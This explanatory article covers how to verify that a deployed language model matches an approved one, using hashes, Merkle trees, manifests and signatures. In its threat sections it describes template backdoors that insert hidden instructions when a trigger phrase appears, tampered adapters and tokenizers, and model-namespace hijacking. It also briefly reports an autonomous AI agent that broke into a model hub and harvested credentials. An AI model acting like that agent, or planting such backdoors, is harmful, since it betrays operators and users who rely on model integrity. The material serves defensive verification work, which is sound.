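# Verifying AI models with a hash-rooted chain of trust and semantic tests

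## What can change between an approved model and a running one

Model verification means establishing that the AI system answering users is the one that somebody tested and approved. Evaluators test one set of files on one machine, but users usually get a copy, which other people may have made months later, converted to another format and started on hardware the evaluators never saw. At any of these points, an error or an attacker can make the copy differ from the original. Engineers can check for differences by comparing the two with cryptographic hashing, which condenses any amount of data into one short value, or by running the copy on chosen inputs and judging the outputs.

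### The parts of a deployed model

Almost all of a language model's data is a list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and the computer combines them with the input text to work out the next piece of output. The running example from here on is a model with 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, which occupy 16 billion bytes, or 128 billion bits.

A model's parameters are numbers, and it needs other components to turn them into a working system. The architecture, or computation graph, specifies which operations the machine applies to which parameters and in what order. The tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one an integer, because the model can only compute with numbers. Configuration files hold settings such as the number of layers, the token that ends a reply and how randomly the model chooses words. Serving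 code loads the model onto a graphics processor (GPU), receives requests and returns text.

The chat template can also change. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, that runs at every request and turns the conversation into the marked-up sequence the model learned to expect. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that with the wrong markers, answers get worse or fail altogether.

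A hostile template can do much more. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the template of each of eighteen models from seven families, without changing any parameters. The added lines search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If they find it, the template inserts a hidden instruction before anything the operator has written. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. The trigger reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, and the researchers measured no loss when it was absent. The automated security scans at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, did not flag the altered files.

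Small components other than templates can also have a large effect on a model. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a malicious adapter (a modest set of extra parameters that modifies a base model) can change behaviour without altering the base parameters, and a manipulated tokenizer can change how dangerous strings reach the model. Developers often sign or hash model binaries and containers but leave templates and configuration editable and weakly protected, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). For the example model, this protects 16 billion bytes that nobody can usefully edit by hand but leaves exposed a few kilobytes that anyone with a text editor can change. To be worth checking, an approved set has to include every file that shapes behaviour.

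### From training to GPU memory

According to Google's announcement of a library for signing models, building an application on a large model usually takes three stages. One team trains a foundation model, a second fine-tunes it for a task, and a third embeds it in a product. The teams often belong to different companies, and they pass the files from one stage to the next through model hubs such as Hugging Face.

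During training, the people who can alter the model are mostly insiders. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which presents a system for authenticating models as they load, cites the case of an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. Posts on Chinese social media, summarised in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024), alleged code injection, altered parameters and damage of up to $10 million. ByteDance said that the rumoured losses were seriously exaggerated and that its large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024).

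Gan and Ghodsi blame this attack, along with others they list, on a lack of authenticity checks. That seems too strong for ByteDance, at least on the public facts. If somebody interferes with training, the model is already bad when the developers first hash it, and every later copy will match the bad original. Regular checks on training code and saved intermediate states might have caught the intern, but a check on the released model would not have. Google says its approach assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

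At release, the developers pick one checkpoint (a saved state of the parameters), write it to files together with the tokenizer, template and configuration, and upload the files. They may accidentally include the wrong checkpoint, a tokenizer from an earlier version or an outdated template. Anyone with publishing credentials can make the same changes deliberately. Gan and Ghodsi also consider two outside attackers, one on the network between the developer and the hub and one who has taken over the hub.

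In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model hub, and harvested credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but it was assessing its own systems and published this finding while part of the assessment was still under way. A user who had independently recorded the models' digests before the intrusion could have checked the hub's files against them without relying on the company's finding.

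An attacker can also substitute a model at download without breaking into anything. Programs usually fetch a model by its author's name and its title, and when an author deletes an account on Hugging Face, anyone can register the name again. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks describe taking over such a name and uploading their own model under the old title. Google's Vertex AI service, which still listed the original, deployed their model instead, and code inside it gave them access to the environment that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google now scans daily for orphaned models, but a program that fetches a model by name still gets whatever is currently stored under that name.

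The next step is conversion, which changes the model deliberately. Developers typically publish parameters at full precision, and volunteers then quantize them, storing each number in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, the example model shrinks to about 4 billion bytes. Its parameter files no longer match the originals, so the developer's digests can't verify them, and the user has to trust whoever did the conversion. A large part of the open ecosystem works this way. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for quantized models, in April 2026. A GGUF file packs parameters, tokenizer settings and chat template together, so the volunteer who quantizes the parameters can also change the template.

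Format conversion typically gives identical output from identical input, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) observe in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, but training does not. A suspicious user can therefore often check a conversion by repeating it with the same tools and settings and comparing the results, which isn't possible for a training run.

The last step loads the files from disk into GPU memory. A failing disk or memory chip can flip bits, a stale cache can supply an old version, and an administrator or an intruder on the server can replace files. Some file formats also let code run during loading. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in February 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious payloads that worked this way. Gan and Ghodsi's threat model covers only tampering before the model reaches GPU memory, but the running system also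 includes other software, which can be attacked while every model file stays intact. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case from early 2026 in which attackers exploited the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library through which applications call language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials.

### Hash functions, digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. The same input always gives the same digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a single letter or all 16 billion bytes of the example model. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, compares the digest to a fingerprint.

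The comparison is good but not exact, because different inputs with the same digest certainly exist. There are 2^128,000,000,000 possible files of the example's size and only 2^256 possible digests. The user is protected because nobody can find a matching pair. NIST's *Hash Functions* defines collision resistance to mean that it is computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same digest. Second-preimage resistance is the weaker requirement that nobody can find a different input with the same digest as a given input.

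The difficulty of defeating the hash check depends on whether the attacker replaces an approved model or supplies the original. Someone replacing an approved model has to find a different file with the same digest. This is the second-preimage problem, and for SHA-256 the general method is to try around 2^256 inputs. Someone supplying the original could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for testing and ship the other. This requires only a colliding pair, which takes roughly 2^128 attempts to find. Both searches are far beyond any computer for SHA-256, but researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so nobody should use those to verify models.

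A very small change to the input produces a completely different digest. In the standard encoding, the letters "a" and "c" differ by one bit. In hexadecimal, the SHA-256 digest of "a" begins with ca978112 and that of "c" with 2e7d2c03, and the remaining digits differ just as much. This property, which IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* calls avalanche sensitivity, makes it possible to detect a small change in 16 billion bytes by checking a 32-byte digest.

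Hashing also destroys any information about how much a change matters. Suppose one parameter of the example model has the value 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 2-byte number format. Flipping the least significant of its 16 bits changes the value to 0.50390625, which very likely no user will ever notice. Flipping the top bit of the exponent instead changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38, which will probably wreck any computation that uses it. In both cases, one bit out of 128 billion has changed and about half of the digest's 256 bits come out different, so comparing the two new digests with the old one can't show which model is ruined.

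The user also needs a trustworthy source for the correct digest, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can also replace the digest printed beside it. Digital signatures let the user detect such a replacement. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the digest. Nobody without that key could produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the procedure that Gan and Ghodsi describe, the publisher hashes the model and signs the digest, and the user hashes the files that arrived and verifies the signature against the result. The verification fails if someone has altered the model on the way. If a model has many files, the publisher can combine their digests into one root value, for instance with a Merkle tree (a tree in which each digest covers the ones below it), and sign only that value. The user still needs an anchor,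 meaning some reason to trust the root value, such as confidence that the public key belongs to the publisher.

### Two different questions

A structural check compares digests of the stored or loaded data with those of the reference model, the approved copy that serves as the standard, to determine whether the bytes are the approved ones. In a semantic check, someone runs the system on chosen inputs and judges from the outputs whether it behaves acceptably.

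A system can pass the hash check and still fail the semantic tests. Every file of the example model could match its digest even though the operator started the server with an option that replaces the bundled chat template with one for a different model family. The model would then receive conversations in a format it wasn't trained on, and it might ramble or continue by writing the user's side of the dialogue. Hashing the model's files can't detect this, but a handful of test questions would expose it immediately.

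The poisoned template of Fogel and colleagues is the reverse case. The altered template produces the same output as the original on any test that lacks the trigger phrase, so the system passes. A structural check that covers the template detects the change immediately, even if no one has guessed the trigger.

Careful inspection could replace the semantic check for some of the files. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts such as templates and scripts, whose behaviour an engineer can work out by reading them, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. The model's eight billion parameters are trained artifacts, so the only practical way to learn what they do is to run them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) accordingly lists a gap in current practice, which is that integrity checks alone cannot rule out compromised behaviour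 already present in the approved parameters, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off).

An operator also cannot dismiss a structural failure just because the system seems to work. A harmless flip in the last bit of one parameter and a template that hijacks the model when triggered both produce a wrong digest and acceptable test answers. The operator has to treat the mismatch as malicious until somebody has found out which file differs and why.

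## From parameters to one root value

A structural check needs a digest that depends on every parameter and every other file that affects the model's behaviour. The simplest way to get one is to join all the data into one byte string and hash it. Everyone must build the same string from the same model, and different models must never produce the same string. SHA-256 can't enforce either condition, because it hashes bytes without regard to what they represent.

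### Writing the parameters as bytes

A model's parameters come in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A matrix, for example, is a two-dimensional tensor. The example model might have about 300 tensors, and the serving code finds each one by its name.

Software can save the same model as different byte strings. It can write a matrix row by row or column by column, put either byte of a 2-byte number first, and order the tensors alphabetically or by when the model uses them. Two people with identical models but different conventions will get different digests, and each will think the other's copy is damaged. A canonical encoding prevents this by fixing every such choice, so that each model has exactly one byte string.

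A bad encoding can also give two different models the same string, which is worse because nobody gets a warning. The simplest algorithm that Gan and Ghodsi give for Sentry joins the bytes of all the parameter tensors and hashes the result. As printed, it leaves out the tensors' names, shapes and data types. A tensor that holds the numbers 1 to 6 could be a matrix with two rows, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), or one with three rows, (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Both matrices have the same bytes and therefore the same digest, but they do different things to the model's input. Leaving out data types causes the same problem, because the bytes 3F 00 (in hexadecimal) stand for 0.5 in bfloat16 but for 1.75 in float16, another common 2-byte format.

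An attacker could use this gap to change a model by editing only the description of its tensors. Many such edits would crash the loading program, because a matrix of the wrong shape doesn't fit the ones around it. Others would load without an error. For example, if two matrices in a layer have the same size, the attacker can swap their names, and the model will use each in place of the other.

The software hashes each tensor's description together with its numbers. It writes the length of the name, the name, the data type, the number of dimensions, the size of each dimension and finally the numbers. The length marks where the name ends. Without it, if the dimensions directly followed the name, a tensor called "layer1" with a first dimension of 12 and a tensor called "layer11" with a first dimension of 2 could both begin with "layer112".

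A publisher can avoid most of this work by hashing the files as stored on disk. Files in safetensors, a common format for parameters, begin with a header that lists the name, data type, shape and position of every tensor, so a digest of the whole file covers all of these. But the digest also depends on how the parameters are packaged. Saving the same parameters in four files instead of two changes every file digest. File digests are enough for checking a download, but checking parameters already in GPU memory requires digests of the tensors themselves.

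### From blocks to a tree

Suppose the publisher of the example model joins all its tensors in a fixed order, keeps their descriptions in a separate table, and cuts the 16 billion bytes of tensor data into blocks. Blocks of 8,192 bytes, the default size in Sentry, give exactly 1,953,125 blocks. SHA-256 reduces each block to a 32-byte digest, and the digests total 62.5 MB.

A Merkle tree reduces these digests to one by hashing them together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give exact formulas. Their document specifies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, but the formulas work for any list of data. For a list with a single block d[0], the tree's top digest is

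MTH({d[0]}) = HASH(0x00 || d[0])

and for a list D of n blocks, with n greater than 1, it is

MTH(D) = HASH(0x01 || MTH(D[0:k]) || MTH(D[k:n])).

Here, || means joining two byte strings, 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes, and k is the largest power of two smaller than n. D[0:k] is the first k blocks, and D[k:n] is the rest. For the example model, the left side of the tree covers k = 1,048,576 blocks and the right side covers the remaining 904,549. The formula then splits each side the same way until only single blocks remain. Because 1,953,125 lies between 2^20 and 2^21, the tree has 21 levels above the blocks.

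This rule gives every list length its own tree shape without padding. Gan and Ghodsi's trees get a padding node whenever a level has an odd number of nodes, and whether this is safe depends on what that node contains. If it repeats the last digest, the three blocks A, B, C and the four blocks A, B, C, C have the same top digest. The example model has an odd number of blocks, so with this padding, appending a second copy of its last 8,192 bytes would leave the top digest unchanged.

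The prefix bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent confusion between data and digests. Without them, a tree over two blocks, A and B, would have the top digest HASH(HASH(A) || HASH(B)). A different model could consist of a single 64-byte block containing HASH(A) followed by HASH(B). The top digest of a one-block tree is the digest of that block, so both models would have the same top digest, and finding them would not require breaking SHA-256.

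This is of little use to a stranger attacking the example model. It would give a file of about 62.5 million bytes with the right top digest, but the file would contain little except digests and would be useless as a model. A dishonest supplier could do more by choosing two harmful blocks, A and B, adding their digests to a sound model as a short final block, and submitting this model for approval. If the number of blocks was odd, the supplier could later ship a version that ended with A and B instead of their digests, and the top digest would still match.

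With the prefixes, the input for a block always begins with 0x00 and that for an internal node with 0x01. The two inputs can never be equal, so the supplier would need a real collision in SHA-256. Laurie and colleagues say that second-preimage resistance requires this separation, and the documentation for *rfc6962* (pkg.go.dev, 2025), a software package for such logs, gives the same reason for the same two bytes. Research papers often omit the prefixes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) defines a tree in which each node hashes its children without a prefix and a leaf may hold either data or a digest. Implementing that definition literally would reproduce the flaw.

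### Checking and changing a single block

A Merkle tree allows somebody to check one block without having the rest of the model. The verifier needs the block, the trusted top digest and an inclusion proof, which is the list of digests that the verifier can't compute from the block. Laurie and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven blocks, d0 to d6. The proof for d3 contains three digests: c, which covers d2; g, which covers d0 and d1; and l, which covers d4, d5 and d6. The verifier computes

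h = HASH(0x01 || c || HASH(0x00 || d3))

k = HASH(0x01 || g || h)

top = HASH(0x01 || k || l)

and compares the result with the trusted value. Somebody who wanted to pass off a different block as d3 would have to find other inputs that hash to the same top digest, which again means finding a collision.

The verifier also needs the block's position and the total number of blocks. The position determines whether each digest in the proof goes on the left or the right, and the total determines how many digests the proof should contain. If the sender could choose the order of the digests, the verifier would learn only that the block occurs somewhere in the model.

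For one block of the example model, the proof contains at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes. Some proofs are shorter because the tree is lopsided, and the last block needs only 12 digests, or 384 bytes. Larger blocks would shorten the proofs. With blocks of 1,048,576 bytes, there would be 15,259 blocks and 14 levels, so a proof would take 448 bytes. But the verifier would have to fetch and hash a megabyte of parameters to check even one number.

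Changing a block also takes little computation. If the publisher corrects one parameter, the software rehashes the 8,192-byte block and then recomputes the nodes, at most 21, on the path from that block to the top. Each node's input is 65 bytes (the prefix and two digests), so the software hashes less than 10,000 bytes in total instead of 16 billion. The publisher must have kept the digests of the unchanged parts, and storing the complete tree takes about 125 MB.

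A user who checks a copy from an untrusted source has to hash all 16 billion bytes, with or without a tree. Only someone who already knows which block has changed can avoid this. If the top digest is wrong, the tree helps the user find the changed block. The user compares the two digests below the top with those of the reference model, moves down the side that differs, and repeats the comparison until reaching the block, which takes at most 21 steps.

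*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes using trees this way throughout a model's life. The design has digests for single layers, larger components and the whole model, so after fine-tuning the software only needs to measure the parts that changed. This saves work if the developers freeze most layers, because most of the digests stay valid, but training all the parameters changes nearly every block, so the whole tree needs recomputing.

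### Other ways to combine digests

Instead of using a tree, a publisher can run SHA-256 once over all the data. The function processes its input 64 bytes at a time, and the example model takes about 250 million steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed them up.

A publisher can also make a flat manifest, which is a plain list of digests, and hash the list. Many processors can then work on different blocks at once. Berghoff notes that such a list is enough for a verifier who checks everything, and that only partial checks depend on the properties of a tree. A list with an entry for every block is long, but each entry can cover much more data. One digest for each of 300 tensors would take 9,600 bytes in total. A mismatch would then narrow the damage down only to one tensor, which would average 53 million bytes.

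A lattice hash replaces the tree with addition. The software hashes every block, treats each digest as a row of small numbers and adds the rows column by column. For k blocks M_1 to M_k and a hash function h, Gan and Ghodsi give the formula

LtHash({M_1, ..., M_k}) = h(M_1) + h(M_2) + ... + h(M_k) mod q.

If each column has d bits, q is 2^d, so the software drops any bits that overflow a column. Sentry uses 64-byte digests with 32 columns of 16 bits each.

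To update such a sum, the software subtracts the old block's digest and adds the new one, using no other digests. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, it can also add each layer's digest as soon as it is ready. But this also makes the plain formula unsafe, because swapping two blocks of the example model would leave the sum unchanged. An attacker could also append 65,536 identical blocks, about 537 MB of data, without changing the sum, because 65,536 copies of any number add up to zero in a 16-bit column.

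The software can prevent both by hashing each block together with its index, adding h(i || M_i) instead of h(M_i). A block then has a different digest at every position. Gan and Ghodsi say that Sentry does this to stop reordering attacks. But their printed algorithm for hashing layer by layer prefixes each block with only its layer number. Code that followed the algorithm exactly would still let an attacker swap two blocks within a layer.

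Even with indices, 64 bytes seem too few for a model of this size. An attacker can prepare many variants of each block, for instance by changing the least significant bits of some parameters, and then search for a combination that gives the sum they want. The search gets easier as the number of blocks grows. With a million blocks and a 512-bit sum, the best-known general method (the generalized birthday attack) needs roughly 2^45 steps, which a well-equipped attacker can manage. Designers therefore usually make these sums much longer, around 2,000 bytes.

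A lattice hash also offers no short proof that a single block belongs to the model. The publisher cannot prove this by supplying the sum of all the other digests, because anyone can subtract a false block's digest from the published sum and present the difference as the sum of the others. To tell whether the difference is genuine, the verifier needs the separate digests and the blocks behind them.

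For the example model with 8,192-byte blocks, the four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Parallel work | Hashing after one block changes | Finding a damaged block | Proof for one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequential hash | None | Everything from that block to the end | Impossible from the digest | Up to 16 GB of other data |
| Flat manifest of block digests | All blocks at once, then one pass over the list | One block and the 62.5 MB list | Compare the lists | The 62.5 MB list |
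| Merkle tree | All blocks at once, then each level | One block and up to 21 nodes | Up to 21 steps down the stored tree | At most 672 bytes |
| Lattice hash | All blocks at once, in any order | The old block and the new one | Impossible from the sum; needs stored block digests | No short proof |

A tree is worth using when people update only part of a model, hold only some of its data or need to find which part of a copy is wrong. It has little benefit except speed for someone who always checks the whole model and only wants to know whether it matches.

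### Trees with shorter proofs

The Merkle trees above are binary, so each node has two children. With more children per node, the tree has fewer levels, but the proof grows because it includes all the siblings at every level. For n blocks and B children per node, a proof contains about (B − 1) × log_B(n) digests. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) compares Merkle trees with two designs that avoid sending the siblings.

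A Verkle tree replaces the hash at each node with a vector commitment. The software finds a polynomial f that equals the first child's value at one fixed point, the second child's value at another, and so on. The commitment is the value of f at a secret point, in a disguised form that doesn't reveal the point. To prove that the child at point ω has the value y, the prover shows that f(X) − y is divisible by X − ω, which is true only if f(ω) = y. The proof is one short value, however many siblings the child has. A Terkle tree, the authors' own design, arranges the children in a grid with several dimensions and uses a polynomial with one variable for each dimension. These polynomials take less work to compute.

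Baser and colleagues measured all three trees with 64 children per node and up to 64^4 (about 16.8 million) leaves. The Merkle tree was the fastest to build and the fastest at producing proofs. At the largest size, the Verkle tree took about a hundred times as long to build as the Merkle tree. The Terkle tree was up to 29 times faster to build than the Verkle tree and up to 67 times faster at producing proofs. Verification was slowest with the Merkle tree, at about 17 seconds, compared with 63 milliseconds for the Verkle tree and 12 milliseconds for the Terkle tree.

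The reported 17 seconds for Merkle verification is hard to believe for a single proof. With 64 children and four levels, a proof consists of 252 digests, or 8,064 bytes, which an ordinary processor can hash in well under a millisecond. The 17 seconds probably include many proofs or some overhead in the test program. The reported speed-ups don't entirely fit the times either. The paper says the Terkle tree verifies 14 times faster than the Verkle tree, but the times it gives, 12 and 63 milliseconds, differ by a factor of only about five.

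Using 64 children per node also puts the Merkle tree at a disadvantage. A binary Merkle tree with the same number of leaves has 24 levels, so its proofs take 768 bytes instead of the 8,064 needed with 64 children. For a deployment with the language model LLaMA2-13B, the paper reports that the path through the Terkle tree also takes 768 bytes. The paper acknowledges that Terkle trees lose efficiency when nodes have few children, so each design should be compared at its best, and in that comparison the Terkle tree has no clear advantage in proof size.

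Verkle and Terkle trees also depend on a trusted setup. Somebody has to generate the secret point and then destroy it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. A Merkle tree has no such secret. Baser and colleagues designed their trees to check that a remote server really ran the model, so the trees commit to activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it answers. For parameters that sit unchanged in storage, a binary Merkle tree is simpler and requires less trust.

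### One root for the whole system

The top digest of the tree covers only the numbers in the tensors. The publisher can use one more manifest to bind it to the tensors' descriptions and all the other files. For the example model, the manifest would record the parameter tree's hash function, block size, number of blocks and top digest, along with the table of tensor names, data types, shapes and positions. It would also list the path and digest of the tokenizer, the chat template, the configuration and any other file that affects behaviour. The publisher writes the manifest in a canonical form, for instance with the paths in alphabetical order, and hashes it to get the root value, 32 bytes that depend on everything in the approved set.

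The root value doesn't cover files that the manifest leaves out. If the template isn't listed, two systems that differ only in their templates have the same root. The verifying software should therefore check the listed files and reject any others, because some loading programs look for optional files, such as a separate template, and use them if present.

Manifests can be more detailed than this without getting large. Gan and Ghodsi's signed record for ResNet152, an image-recognition network, takes 558 bytes with a single digest and about 294 KB with a digest for each of its 932 layers, which they put at 0.11% of the storage used. If someone fine-tunes a model and claims to have left certain layers frozen, a user can check by comparing the digests of those layers with the originals.

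The use of a single root for different kinds of material predates today's language models. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, wanted to let outsiders verify how a network had been trained. He put descriptive data, the network's structure, the training procedure, the order of the training data and the initial weights into one hash tree with a signed root. A developer can then reveal some parts and keep others private, because the proof for a revealed part contains only digests of the rest. Berghoff says these digests leak no information about the data. That is reasonable for large blocks of parameters, but a short configuration file may have only a few plausible versions, and an outsider could hash each one to see which matches the digest.

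Adapters make a common root especially useful. In the popular LoRA method, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W of the base model. The system computes with

W' = W + (α / r) × B × A

where r is the number of columns in B and α is a setting that controls the strength of the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 16, then A and B together have 131,072 parameters, against about 16.8 million in W. The same base model can therefore serve many purposes with small additions.

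Spoczynski and Melara argue that a check has to cover both the base and the adapter and preserve the cryptographic link between them. Separate digests don't provide this link. Suppose a company has two versions of its base model, with tensors of the same shapes, and has tested an adapter only with the newer one. If an operator loads the adapter onto the older version by mistake, both sets of files match their published digests, but nobody has evaluated the combination. A manifest that lists the newer base and the adapter gives a root value that the wrong pair can't match.

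The manifest has to include the settings that determine how the parts fit together. Raising α from 16 to 32 doubles the adapter's effect without changing any parameter in the base or the adapter. If the system uses several adapters, the manifest should give the role of each and, where it matters, the order in which the software applies them. If the base and the adapter each come with a template, the manifest should also specify which one the system uses.

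Once the parts have their own digests, each combination takes little extra computation. A company with 5 base models and 20 adapters has up to 100 pairs, but it needs to hash only 25 sets of parameters, plus a short manifest for each pair. Spoczynski and Melara point out that some systems combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime, and that existing methods can't attest to such a composition and still check its components efficiently. A server that picks an adapter for each request could use a separate root for each pair it is allowed to serve. This becomes awkward if the server may mix several adapters freely, because the number of combinations grows very quickly.

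Some operators merge the adapter into the base to save work during use. They compute W' once and store it in place of W. The merged parameters match neither the base's digest nor the adapter's, so the merged model needs its own tree and root value. A user who has both original parts can check the merge by repeating it, as with a format conversion.

Replacing a small component takes almost no hashing. If the publisher corrects the chat template, the software hashes the new template and the new manifest, a few kilobytes in all, and reuses the top digest of the 16 billion bytes of parameters.

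## How the root value is made trustworthy

A root value printed on the model's download page protects users only against accidental damage, because an attacker who takes over the page can replace both the model and the root value. The documentation of modelstamp, a small tool on PyPI (the main index of Python software), contains the same warning about checksums.

*Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) makes a similar point about a program that checks a model's size and SHA-256 digest before running it on a local computer. A match does not establish who supplied the expected digest, so the program labels its reports "integrity_only".

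Modelstamp can also mix a secret key into the hash, a method called HMAC. An attacker without the key can't compute the right value for a replacement. But users need the same key to check the value, and anyone with the key can forge one, so the method works inside one company but not for a public model with a million users.

Everybody should be able to check a public model's root value, but almost nobody should be able to change it. Publishers and operators can anchor it in four main ways: sign it with a known key, sign it under a known identity with a public log, put it in storage that an attacker can't write to, or keep it in a protected hardware register.

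### Signing with a known key

Users who check a publisher's signature must already have the right public key from somewhere other than the download page. An attacker who wants them to accept a false root has to steal the private key or trick them into accepting a false public key. Updates are easy because the publisher signs the new root with the same key, so users can keep the public key they have.

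OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for such signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signature goes into a separate file, so nobody has to modify or repackage the model.

To sign the example model, the publisher runs a program that makes a manifest of all the files and signs it. The program then puts the manifest, the signature and whatever the user needs for checking, such as a certificate, into one JSON file. (A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation.)

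If the publisher signed each file separately, a mixture of files from different releases would pass verification, just as a mismatched base model and adapter pass when they have separate digests. For this reason, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest listing the digests of all the files. The guidance makes the root value optional, as a short name for the model in other documents. Leaving out the root value has little effect on security. Common signature algorithms start by hashing whatever they sign, so a signature on the manifest already depends on a single digest of it.

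CoSAI advises users verifying a model to check first whether their organisation trusts the signer. The software then checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares every digest with the signed list. If any digest doesn't match, the whole model fails verification. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying a model when it reaches a hub, when somebody selects it for an application and when it becomes the starting point for another model.

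The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To check a model, a user downloads it with its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs the OMS tool. In NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the same online service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Users can avoid this by using a certificate saved from an earlier visit, or by comparing the newly downloaded one with a copy from another source.

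NVIDIA gives Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, as one example of a signed model. NVIDIA's signature can show that NVIDIA published these files, but not that they match the ones Meta produced. NVIDIA also signs just before publication, so an insider could have changed the model between training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, which would cover that interval.

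### Signing with an identity

Somebody has to guard a long-lived private key for years, and a thief can use it without anyone noticing. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces it with a key that the publisher uses once.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer signs a model. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a token. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the developer's identity to a new public key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signing tool signs the manifest with the matching private key, which is then no longer needed. It records the signature and certificate in a public log and keeps a proof that the log contains them.

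The log is a Merkle tree like the one over the model's blocks, except that each leaf is a signing event. Proofs of inclusion work the same way. The operator can only add entries, since deleting or altering one would make the top digest inconsistent with the digests that outsiders had already saved.

If a user downloads the model a year later, the certificate will have expired. The signature still passes because the proof shows it was made while the certificate was valid.

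The user must specify whose signature to accept. If any valid Sigstore signature were enough, an attacker could alter the model, sign it with a personal Google account and pass verification. The OMS tool therefore has no default signer. IBM signs models in its Granite family this way, and the verification command in its instructions names both an IBM e-mail address and IBM's own identity provider. Naming the provider matters because another provider might let a stranger register the same address. IBM describes model signing as experimental and warns of breaking changes.

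An automated pipeline can also be the signer. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) identifies a GitHub pipeline by its repository, workflow file and branch. Anyone who can change that file on that branch can sign as the publisher, so the signature's security depends on who is allowed to edit the code.

With this anchor, users have to trust the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log. An attacker has to take over the publisher's account or compromise the provider or the authority to get a false root accepted. The publisher releases a new root by logging in and signing again, and users keep checking for the same identity.

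An insider with access to the signing identity can release a new model as if the company had signed it, and every user's check will pass. Monitoring the log only prevents the insider from doing this secretly, so Sigstore's announcement goes too far when it claims that monitoring means a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company". Because the log only helps if somebody is watching it, the tool's documentation tells signers to monitor it for unexpected uses of their identity.

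### The signing tool and the files it skips

As of May 2026, the tool's latest listed version was 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025. Its package page still classified it as alpha software, although OpenSSF had announced version 1.0 as the first stable release. Red Hat publishes its own build, which PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) lists as a technology preview.

By default, the tool skips files in the model's folder that the version-control program Git creates for its own use. IBM's command also skips a Git settings file. Skipping these files is harmless as long as none of them affects the model.

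Since version 1.1.0, the tool has recorded in the signature which files the signer left out, and it can leave out the same files during verification, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The publisher should check that list carefully, because an attacker can change any file on it without invalidating the signature.

The same version added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is dangerous if the loading program looks for optional files, because an attacker could add a separate chat template and the check would still pass. The option is convenient for people who keep notes or logs beside a model, but moving those files elsewhere is safer.

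Sigstore's release notes also describe a serious bug in the tool's command line, fixed in version 1.0.1. When verification failed, the program also printed that it had passed and exited with the success code. A deployment script that relied on the exit code would have accepted a tampered model. The bug involved no flaw in SHA-256 or the signatures, so anyone who relies on a check also has to trust the program that performs it.

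### Read-only storage

An operator can also store the expected root where an attacker can't change it. A device maker might write the 32-byte root into a chip's one-time fuses or into memory with a physical write-protect switch. The verifying software reads the root from there, so it doesn't need a signature or a network connection.

The verifier must trust whoever wrote the root value. An attacker can change it only with physical access or by exploiting a flaw in its protection. A read-only setting in the operating system is much weaker, because an administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can usually turn it off.

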